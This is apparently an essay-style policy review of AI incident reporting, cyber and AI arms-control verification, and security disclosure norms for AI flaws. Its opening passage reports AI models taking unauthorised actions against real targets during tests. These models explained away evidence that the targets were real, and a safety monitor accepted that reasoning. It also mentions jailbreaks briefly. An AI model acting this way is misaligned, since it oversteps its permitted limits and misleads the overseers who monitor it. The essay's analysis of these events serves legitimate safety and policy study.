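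By September Anthropic had changed its mind, after further experiments suggested that the models had explained away evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their task recklessly. The company regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. One of its new monitoring systems, tested on the most worrying transcript, made a similar mistake by accepting the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Rid and Buchanan had found motive harder to establish than method, and this was true here even with a nearly complete record of the intruder's actions.

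Irregular's tests were involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, and Willison links the company to OpenAI's disclosures too. An inquiry by one developer could easily miss a cause that several of them share. Davis and colleagues at RAND wanted a permanent attribution body partly so that it could examine linked attacks together. The nearest equivalent in these cases is METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. METR has wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, but only because Anthropic agreed to it, whereas under RAND's plan the victim would have requested the investigation.

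Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported a further case on 4 August, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions during the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for these tests.

### Deadlines for reporting

California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require it within 72 hours. The EU's data protection law also gives companies 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, and a 2022 US law sets the same deadline for reporting cyber incidents that affect critical infrastructure. The matching deadlines don't prove that New York copied these laws. The influence on Anthropic's July report is clearer, because the company says it followed a "blameless postmortem culture",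 a practice that software engineers developed for learning from failures.

Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its report on 30 July. It could have met either deadline if the laws applied, but they may not, because California's definition of a critical safety incident depends largely on death, injury or catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress that month, would exclude accidents of this kind more directly. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, it would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

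Public databases can't make up for missing reports. The OECD logged the Meta case in its incident monitor (*Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing*, 2026) only after the news had come out. The state deadlines have a similar limit because they start when the developer learns of an incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January intrusion. Neither law would have made it look sooner, and a developer that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to report.

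## Cyber arms control and the argument that it cannot be verified

A state that breaks an arms control agreement will usually try to hide it. Governments never agreed on an arms control treaty for cyberspace, and a common explanation is that nobody could have verified compliance. This explanation reached AI governance early, through an article by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan that Dafoe cited in the 2018 research agenda. Their argument applies well to AI software but much less well to the chips used to train it.

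### Russia's proposals and the Western refusals

In September 1998 Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, sent the UN a draft resolution that raised the idea of banning the most dangerous "information weapons". The General Assembly adopted a milder text that December, which asked governments for their views and left out the ban. The United States replied the following year that it was too early to draft general principles.

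Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code of conduct in September 2011. States that accepted it would promise not to use networks for aggression and not to spread information weapons. They would also help each other curb information that incited terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermined another country's political stability or its spiritual and cultural environment. In January 2015 the same four states, joined by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, circulated a revised code. It dropped the promise about information weapons and said that people have the same rights online as offline, but that governments may restrict expression in some circumstances. The sponsors never put either code to a vote.

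Western governments objected mainly to the clauses on information. Nye (2015), in *Why we need global rules to prevent cyber war*, wrote that the Russian and Chinese idea of information security was unacceptable to democracies because it could legitimise censorship. The United States also thought existing international law was enough. In its review of 2018, SIPRI described the gap between the American and Russian positions as a barrier to progress at the UN. Some American lawyers also suspected bad faith. Opinio Juris' *A Cybersecurity Treaty?* (2011) warned that a state could campaign for a treaty in public while quietly developing the means to break it deniably, so that the treaty would bind only the honest parties.

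The other side suspected that the United States, the leading cyber power, did not want to be bound. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who had served in the Bush administration, largely agreed in *Cybersecurity Treaties*, a sceptical 2011 essay. He thought the United States would not give up any of the National Security Agency's spying tools, and he noted that nobody in Washington had said publicly what it would give up. His main example was a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to ban cyberattacks on civilian targets but allow espionage and attacks on military ones. The ban would have protected America's vulnerable private networks while leaving it free to spy and attack military targets, which it did best. China would have gained little because its civilian networks were reportedly more secure.

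Both suspicions were reasonable, and neither depended on whether a treaty could be verified. A treaty on Russia's terms would have been unacceptable to democracies even if inspectors could have fully verified compliance. The refusals are therefore weak evidence that cyber arms control failed because nobody could verify it.

Governments did agree on narrower measures. Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018) lists the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and the G20's promise not to hack for commercial gain, and observes that diplomats had put more effort into norms than treaties. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a cybercrime convention that Russia had sought, but it covers criminals, not state weapons. Nye had expected states to cooperate most easily against criminals and terrorists, as the Cold War superpowers had found it easier to agree on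 problems involving third parties.

### The sceptics' claims

Goldsmith, and Borghard and Lonergan in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018), make several separate arguments, some better than others.

One problem is deciding what to ban. Arms control treaties define weapons in precise technical terms, but states keep their cyber weapons secret and constantly change them. Banning certain effects is no easier, since even the attacker may not be able to predict them. Banning attacks on certain targets is also hard because soldiers and civilians use many of the same networks. Lawfare's *On Cyber Arms Control (Apropos of the New York Times Editorial)* accepts that governments need to know what a cyber weapon is before they can regulate it. Goldsmith points out that countries agreed on the Budapest Convention only by using vague definitions, even though it dealt with ordinary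 crimes, and that the United States still attached more than half a dozen declarations and reservations.

Goldsmith argues that the same code can serve both espionage and attack. This differs from the more familiar point that it can serve both attack and defence, as when security testers use attackers' tools to find weaknesses. A program that copies records from a bank's network today could erase them tomorrow, and its owner may not have decided whether to use it that way. No major power would agree to ban spying, so a treaty would have to tolerate the program until someone used it to cause damage. A state that secretly rebuilds a banned missile force usually needs months or years, which gives its rivals time to respond, but they may have no warning before a cyber weapon is used.

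Borghard and Lonergan, then at the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, focus on counting and inspection. Inspectors can count warheads and watch soldiers destroy them, but a government that deletes a program can keep a copy or write it again. A count would also mean little because many cyber weapons work against only one system. And since programmers can write malicious software almost anywhere, inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, where they would learn the weaknesses that an attacker wants to know.

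States used satellites to check compliance with many Cold War agreements, since a satellite can photograph a missile base without anyone entering it. The nearest equivalent in cyberspace is breaking into the other side's networks. Borghard and Lonergan observe that the victim may be unable to tell whether the intruder is checking compliance or preparing an attack, so an attempt to verify a treaty could start the crisis it was meant to prevent.

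Finally, governments don't control everyone with the relevant skills. A treaty could make each state responsible for attacks from its territory, but Goldsmith thought this would require the American government to monitor private networks on a scale that the public would not accept. China might also demand that the United States stop the activists who help people get around Chinese censorship, some of whom the American government was funding.

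Most of these claims count against limits on possessing cyber weapons. A ban on shutting down hospitals only requires investigators to work out afterwards who did it, not to count programs, and they have become much better at that since 2011. But the evidence still arrives after the damage. Borghard and Lonergan did not reject all cooperation, and they developed one alternative in *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* (2018).

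### How much detection a treaty needs

Verification can deter cheating without being perfect. Suppose that, compared with keeping the agreement, a state gains 10 if it cheats without being caught and loses 30 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 30 × p on average. This falls below zero when p is more than 25%, so inspectors could deter a state from cheating even if they would miss most violations.

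The threshold rises with the gain from cheating. If successful cheating gained 90 instead of 10, the chance of detection would have to exceed 75%. It also matters whether detection leads to punishment. Suppose investigators notice 40% of violations but are sure enough to justify retaliation in only half of those cases. The chance of punishment is then 20%, and cheating is worthwhile even if it gains only 10. Goldsmith makes this point by imagining an adviser who tells the president that they are 38% sure China was responsible.

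Inspections also carry a security risk for the state that admits them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) presents a formal model in which an agreement must make cheating visible enough to deter it without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it learned to attack or arm. Better inspections make cheating easier to detect but also reveal more, and in some cases no level of inspection satisfies both requirements.

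The numbers in the next table are invented to show how this works. The threshold is still 25%, and an agreement saves the inspected state 6 in military spending, so the state will refuse any inspections that would reduce its security by more than 6.

| What the treaty limits | Method of checking | Chance of detection | Security cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Spies watching shipyards | 60% | 0 | Works |
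| Uranium enrichment | Inspectors at a few plants | 50% | 2 | Works |
| Cyber weapons | Spying from outside | 5% | 0 | Too little detection |
| Cyber weapons | Inspectors in all military networks | 20% | 9 | Fails both tests |
| Cyber weapons | Inspectors in all government networks | 40% | 20 | Too costly |

Coe and Vaynman contrast warships with cyber weapons because a warship is large and looks different from civilian ships. Their historical cases follow the same pattern. Between the world wars, the most successful attempt to limit conventional arms covered large warships, which governments could monitor through espionage. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had suspended its banned programmes by 1996. It feared that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

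In their model, if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, two states could always find an agreement that suited both, however tempting it was to cheat. The state that wanted the limit could offer the other something in return. Goldsmith, however, thought that cyber powers' interests might clash even with perfect verification. According to Rosenzweig (2013), the legal scholar Michael Glennon also predicted in *The Dark Future of International Cybersecurity Regulation* that states were unlikely to accept new rules on cyber weapons. The disagreement depends partly on whether a state such as the United States would ever make the necessary offer, which the model allows but cannot guarantee.

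### Which claims apply to AI

A trained model has most of the features that made cyber weapons hard to control. Its weights are a file that anyone with access can copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors who watched a company delete the file could not tell whether another copy existed. The same model may also help one person repair a security flaw and another exploit it.

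Training the model, by contrast, takes thousands of specialised chips, which can't be copied like files. These chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells, and three companies make the high-speed memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports these details and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to their owners from public information. Nobody could compile such a figure for cyber weapons. Vermeer found the same advantage of physical things in the history of nuclear governance.

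Chips also make it easier to define what an agreement restricts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) accepts that negotiators would ideally ban dangerous AI itself, but finds this intractable because the dangers are too poorly understood. It therefore aims to verify that nobody is using chips for large training runs. Negotiators can express such a limit as a number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP). The limit is precise but only a proxy for danger, so a state could comply with it and still build something harmful.

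Private actors are also less of a problem with AI. Anyone with a laptop can write malware, whereas a large training run needs a data centre that a government can find and regulate. But inspection would still expose secrets, because AI data centres contain valuable models, training methods and customers' data that a rival's inspectors might steal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites Coe and Vaynman on this point and makes confidentiality a condition of its whole design. It takes its starting framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The documented influences are therefore a general theory of arms control and a nuclear institution, while research on cyber weapons mostly supplied a warning about the difficulty of verification.

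### What the proposals would detect

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals published between 2024 and 2025. They divide the task into finding existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and checking what known chips are doing. They found that the proposals gave the most attention to the last of these. If factories and regulators tracked every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began.

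Baker and colleagues designed six largely separate layers of verification, so that a cheat who got past one might still be caught by another.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which program and model a chip ran | The supplier might have built in a back door |
| Devices on the cables between chips | Data exchanges that don't match the declared work | Engineers still have to develop and test them |
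| Power meters and other sensors | More computing than the operator declared | Small violations disappear in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Secret projects or false declarations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret projects | Others can't easily check the evidence |

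The cable devices and the power sensors suggest a way around Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Suppose a company declares that it spent a month training a particular model. A sensor records how much power the chips used, and a small computer cluster that both sides trust repeats selected parts of the run. If the results match and the power use is consistent with the declared run, the inspectors have good evidence that the declaration is true without receiving the model. Building a cluster and sensors that both sides trust would first require solving a hard engineering problem.

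Much of this equipment isn't ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. Cloud companies can already use billing records to see who is renting many chips. In one set of tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A secure meter inside each chip might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, chip production may be less concentrated.

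Current chips would be a poor substitute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary by Scher and others, concedes that the chips' security would probably not withstand a determined government. The draft also relies on whistleblowers, who could range from AI researchers to the technicians who install cooling systems. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), by Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, recounts how the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, by running a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The case supports whistleblower programmes but is hardly reassuring, since the treaty itself failed to detect the violation.

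### Hidden sites and smaller training runs

Satellites are good at finding large data centres because of their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling towers, which look odd beside such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in its sample. The sample is too small to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody in the test was trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberate concealment could make it impossible to rule out even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though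 the largest would be difficult to hide.

How much this matters depends on the limit that a treaty sets. Proposed limits on training range from 10²⁴ operations in Scher and colleagues' draft to 10²⁷ in two others. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. The next table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach three possible limits.

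| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP mostly need to find the largest sites, which they can probably do. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is harder to verify because a site that looks like a supermarket could exceed it in a month. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore calls for monitoring any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which would mean checking far more places and many more legitimate users.

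As AI development becomes more efficient, treaties need lower limits on computing power. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips for a month today, and better methods halve the requirement every year. After four years it needs only 625. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring in smaller sites that are harder to find. Tracking chips from the factory is less affected by these gains, because inspectors already know where each chip is, whatever its owner could do with it. But Baker and colleagues restrict their system to thousands of chips running for months, because covering anything smaller would require more precise measurements and could intrude on ordinary computer users.

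Limits on training also do little to restrict what people do with a model afterwards. Running or modifying a finished model can take far fewer chips than training it. The draft treaty prohibits further training above 10²³ operations, but a hundred H100s could reach that limit in about a month inside their container. Baker and colleagues suggest encrypting the weights so that only monitored chips can use them. This could work for a model that its developer has kept secure, but not for one that people have already downloaded.

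Limits on military AI may be especially difficult to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes limits on computing power as a possible basis for verifiable agreements. Its hypothesis is that computing power is more closely related to particular risks in military systems than in AI generally. But Baker and colleagues observe that small models may often be enough for narrow military tasks. If they are right, a state could build a useful targeting system without coming near any limit on large-scale training.

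Some researchers would therefore restrict the research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check such restrictions, including methods for finding secret projects and monitoring high-risk organisations. These restrictions face the problem that Borghard and Lonergan described, because a better training method may be a few pages of mathematics that a researcher can write down anywhere, copy for free and test on a small number of chips.

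## Computer security practice as a model for handling AI misuse

Governments would struggle to restrict a research finding that fits on a few pages, but its discoverers can still decide whether to publish it. Computer security researchers have argued about this choice for decades, because a description of a software flaw helps both programmers trying to repair it and criminals trying to exploit it. AI researchers borrowed computer security's rules for publication and its methods for finding flaws.

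### How security teams find and report flaws

A security team usually starts with threat modelling, which means listing what it wants to protect, who might attack it and what each attacker could do. A hospital might worry about a teenage hacker, a ransomware gang and a foreign intelligence service. Better passwords might stop the teenager, but the hospital would also need backups to recover from a ransomware attack.

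Red teaming tests whether an organisation's defences work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) describes a "red team" of security experts or staff who attack the organisation within limits that prevent lasting damage. A "blue team" may try to stop them. A hospital's red team, for example, might send fake emails to see which employees give away their passwords.

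Bug bounties extend the search for flaws to outsiders. A company offers cash to anyone who finds a flaw in its product and reports it privately. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder gives the company time to prepare a fix before publishing the details. If a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator can pass the report to all of them. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, does this work and publishes a standard handbook on it, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*.

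Finally, shared catalogues such as CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) give each publicly known flaw its own number, so the hospital can check that the flaw in a government warning is the one its supplier says it has fixed.

### The dispute over deadlines

Researchers and software companies took a long time to agree on when to publish security flaws. Researchers complained that companies ignored private reports, and companies complained that publishing flaws helped criminals. CRN's *What Constitutes Responsible Disclosure?* describes an early set of guidelines, the RFPolicy, which told researchers to contact the company privately and give it enough time to fix the flaw, after which they were free to publish. People still disagreed about how much time was enough.

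Microsoft coined the term "responsible disclosure", according to eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions*. The term implied that anyone who published sooner was irresponsible, and many specialists now prefer the more neutral "coordinated disclosure".

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gave companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Google (2015) extended the rule to all its researchers, arguing that attackers put far more effort into finding flaws than defenders do and so often know about a flaw already. Microsoft objected that publishing a flaw before a fix exists doesn't help most customers. According to TechTarget, Microsoft said the vast majority take no action themselves and rely on the software's maker for an update.

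Both arguments have some force, but deadlines seem to make companies work faster. The Zero Day Initiative, which collects reports of flaws and passes them to vendors, told eWeek that nine years of its own data showed companies producing patches more quickly in response to deadlines. It had cut its deadline from 180 days to 120. However, the initiative was defending its own policy, and faster patches are not necessarily better.

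Much of the industry has since settled on something close to Google Project Zero's current rule (2019). If a company releases a fix on day 50, Project Zero publishes the details on day 80, so that users have a month to install it. If there is no fix by day 90, Project Zero publishes anyway.

### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017. Its 26 authors included Allan Dafoe; Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI; two employees of the security company Endgame; and Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. One of its four main recommendations was to identify best practices in fields with more experience of dual-use research, "such as computer security", and apply them to AI where they fit.

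Brundage and colleagues were surest about red teaming, which the workshop's participants considered clearly valuable for AI. They also suggested studying confidential ways to report flaws in AI systems, bounties for finding them, testing tools and secure chips. They posed much of this as questions, such as what the equivalent of a patch would be for an AI system, and whether such systems were so insecure that reporting each flaw privately would be pointless.

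They went further on openness, at a time when AI researchers published most of their work and often their code. Security researchers already held back details of a flaw until the maker had a chance to fix it, and Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI researchers should sometimes delay or withhold results too. They proposed exploring several arrangements:

- assessing the risks of some kinds of research before publication;
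- letting customers use a system over the internet while its owner keeps the code, limits the speed of use and bans malicious uses;
- sharing sensitive results only with trusted organisations, much as companies already share information about cyberattacks.

Openness is a matter of degree, because someone with only a vague description of a system needs far more skill to reproduce it than someone with the trained model and a tutorial. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which criminals could use for fraud but security testers might also need. They warned companies not to use fears of misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy. Some workshop participants thought concentration of power was the greatest threat from AI, and keeping the best systems under central control could make it worse.

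The leading developers now offer access to most of their best models over the internet without releasing the models themselves. This is weak evidence that the 2018 report influenced them, because they had strong commercial reasons to do it.

### GPT-2 and staged release

The report's influence on OpenAI's next major language model is much clearer. Brundage had joined OpenAI by then, and he, Clark and Amodei co-wrote *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which OpenAI published on 14 February 2019 to announce GPT-2. Dafoe commented on a draft. Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that Brundage had been heavily involved in the decision about GPT-2's release.

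GPT-2 was trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it published only a small version in what it called "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the full model, but it hoped to limit who did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. In May it adopted a policy of staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects in between.

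| Date in 2019 | Size of the model released (parameters) | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Withheld the training code and dataset |
| May | 355 million | Offered the larger versions to research partners |
| August | 774 million | Said that misuse or a partner's findings could still change its plans |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a tool for detecting GPT-2's text |

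OpenAI's technical report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) included a threat model with three tiers of attacker: people with little skill or money, people able to build a malicious product, and well-funded professionals such as state-backed groups.

OpenAI's partners tested some of the risks. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. OpenAI became more willing to release the largest version because it scored only slightly higher than the next largest. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist propaganda.

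OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 comments on a website are machine-written and that the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human-written comments. It would flag 950 machine-written comments and 4,950 human-written ones, so about 84% of the flagged comments would be human-written.

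By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't show that the delay prevented misuse, since no company had released a comparable model all at once, and OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. The delay did give OpenAI's partners time to run their tests.

### What the critics said

Machine-learning researchers were often hostile to OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed it, according to a retrospective by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Many of the researchers suspected a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, told VentureBeat that the decision hurt students and academics with the fewest resources but did little to stop malicious actors from copying the model.

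Howard estimated that reproducing GPT-2 would cost about $100,000. He pointed out that a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily pay that much, but many people who might build defences could not. Still, he welcomed a few months' warning and ended up undecided.

Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and published their version to show how easy it was. An independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would do the same in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after discussions with the company and other researchers. Nobody enforced the norm against release, and Leahy was the only one of the three who followed it.

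EFF criticized the analogy itself on two grounds. Coordinated disclosure ends in publication, but in February OpenAI had given no date for releasing the full model. There was also no company OpenAI could ask to fix the problem, because the weakness was in society. OpenAI largely resolved the first objection by releasing the full model nine months later, but the release did not address the objection that nobody could supply a patch.

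Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, thought the public could protect itself if it knew what language models could do. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, he distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. People who know about Photoshop doubt strange photographs, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, objected that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

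Staged release also requires the developer to secure what it has not yet released. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the model's weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's objection

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) found that both sides of the GPT-2 debate reasoned like computer security researchers. OpenAI borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" from that field, while its critics borrowed the arguments that attackers would build the technology anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy gave no real protection. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, used these arguments to justify publishing the model.

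Shevlane and Dafoe thought the arguments for disclosing flaws often held for software, but that nobody could assume they held for AI. In software, programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many devices install it automatically. Attackers may well find the same flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

In other fields, the same openness can do more harm than good. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in every affected building. Nuclear research is a more extreme example, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours defend against one.

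Their framework implies that publication is more likely to reduce misuse if:

- attackers would probably get the knowledge anyway;
- attackers would find it hard to understand or apply what researchers publish;
- defenders would otherwise miss the problem, and enough of them will work on it;
- an effective defence is possible;
- the defence can reach the people who need it at a reasonable cost.

The first and fourth conditions interact. Suppose ten groups know how to carry out an attack and publication would teach it to 90 more. If each group would do the same damage, publication reduces the total only if it helps defenders prevent more than 90% of the damage all 100 groups would do. If 50 groups already know and publication adds another 50, defenders need to prevent only a little over half. A software patch could prevent more than 90% of the damage, but a public warning about fake text probably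 couldn't.

| | Flaw in a web browser | Mass-produced deceptive text |
|---|---|---|
| Who can fix it | The browser's maker | Websites, employers, schools and readers |
| Likely remedy | A patch | Detection, identity checks and more sceptical readers |
| How well it works | Usually removes the flaw | Misses some fakes and casts doubt on honest writing |
| How it spreads | Automatic updates | People and institutions change their habits |

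Shevlane and Dafoe expected many AI misuses to resemble the right-hand column, because AI can take over roles that people normally play. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting the useful and deeply ingrained habit of recognising people by their voices. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a public warning is not enough, because telling everyone to distrust voices would also burden honest callers.

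They also doubted automatic detection. Attackers can train a system to evade a detector, or discard any output the detector catches. Grover's team found that once a detector had filtered out the obvious fakes, the rest were harder to spot unless the detector received many new examples. Using even a good detector of fake voices might require monitoring private calls.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ask what publication decision they would want everyone in the field to make, and set aside the common objection to secrecy that another team will soon publish the same result. Otherwise, each team could justify publishing by pointing to the others.

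They tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases in AI, and more often than in computer security. They left out the economic and scientific benefits of publishing, so this was not a general case for secrecy. Some social weaknesses are also easy to fix. A company can require staff to call back on a known number before transferring money, which would defeat many voice frauds, but getting millions of families to do the same is harder.

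This objection is strongest when the worry is what an AI system can do. It is much weaker when the worry is a flaw in a system that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can change the system for every user at once.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

AI companies have copied security practice most directly in handling flaws in their own models. Anthropic takes reports through HackerOne and OpenAI through Bugcrowd, two companies that run bug bounties. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting channels: these two, Google's programme, and others run by cybersecurity bodies and AI incident databases.

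The channels had little in common. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three channels allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Google's bounty programme divided attacks that use malicious prompts into four categories but accepted reports on only three. Many of the AI researchers whom Longpre and colleagues spoke to didn't know the channels existed, and some people posted "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) on social media instead.

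A researcher who finds one jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five different forms, because the companies don't usually share reports. Software security has coordinators such as CERT/CC for this problem, but AI researchers were less likely to know about them.

To address this, Longpre and colleagues developed a common form, FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who submit reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted details such as the exact model version and whether the user reached it through a website or another company's product. FLARE-AI first asks for the type of flaw, then shows only the relevant questions. It can send the finished report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. The team included staff from CERT at Carnegie Mellon, so security specialists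 helped adapt their own system for AI.

Collecting evidence of AI misuse can also create a legal risk that bug reports rarely involve. If a model produces sexual images of children, a researcher who saves them as evidence may be committing a crime, whatever the motive. Only one of the 12 channels gave any guidance on this.

Better forms should get reports to the right people, but the 2018 question about what counts as a patch remains open. A programmer can often correct the faulty line of code, but after a developer trains a model to refuse one jailbreak, a reworded version may still work. This makes it hard to say when the flaw is fixed and when the finder should publish. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't update the copies people have already downloaded, so a 90-day deadline may pass with most users no safer.

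### HAWK and the speed of discovery

In 2026 AI systems were finding serious flaws themselves. One of the clearest successes for coordinated disclosure involved HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a website or message is genuine. HAWK's designers had entered it in a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, for signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

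Claude Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to break HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. A machine performing a billion steps a second would need about 585 years for 2⁶⁴ steps and less than five minutes for 2³⁸. Larger versions were still impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would have removed much of its appeal.

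Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, then published it on 28 July and simultaneously announced it on NIST's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK from the competition within a week. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, written for the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) argues that this was good news because the evaluation process had worked.

That is right about HAWK, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Nobody was using the scheme yet, so there were no devices to update. Anthropic knew whom to tell, and NIST had set up the competition so that people would look for such flaws. Researchers could also check the attack easily by running it and seeing whether it recovered the key.

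A second result, an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, was much harder to check. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The Hacker News (2026) identified verification as the bottleneck. Anthropic warns that language models are already finding so many software bugs that people struggle to sort, confirm and repair them.

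Suppose the volunteers who maintain a popular program can fix 20 flaws a month, in the order they arrive, and AI tools begin to report 50 a month. After two months, 60 flaws are waiting, and a newly reported one will take three months to reach the front of the queue. From then on, the volunteers can't fix any new flaw within a 90-day deadline. After six months, the wait is nine months, even if every report is genuine.

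A longer deadline would give the volunteers more time, but it would leave users exposed for longer to anyone else who found the flaw. AI makes rediscovery more likely. The researcher who worked on HAWK was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, and a criminal gang with a similar model might not need an expert either. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, attackers are more likely to get the knowledge anyway, which favours disclosure, but defenders may no longer be able to produce a patch within weeks, which weighs against disclosure.

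Maintainers can reduce the risk from a backlog of reported flaws by fixing the most dangerous ones first, and finders can send a tested patch with each report. The companies whose models find the flaws could also pay for repairs. Bounties mostly reward finding flaws, so as discovery gets cheaper, some of that money might be better spent paying maintainers to check reports and write fixes.

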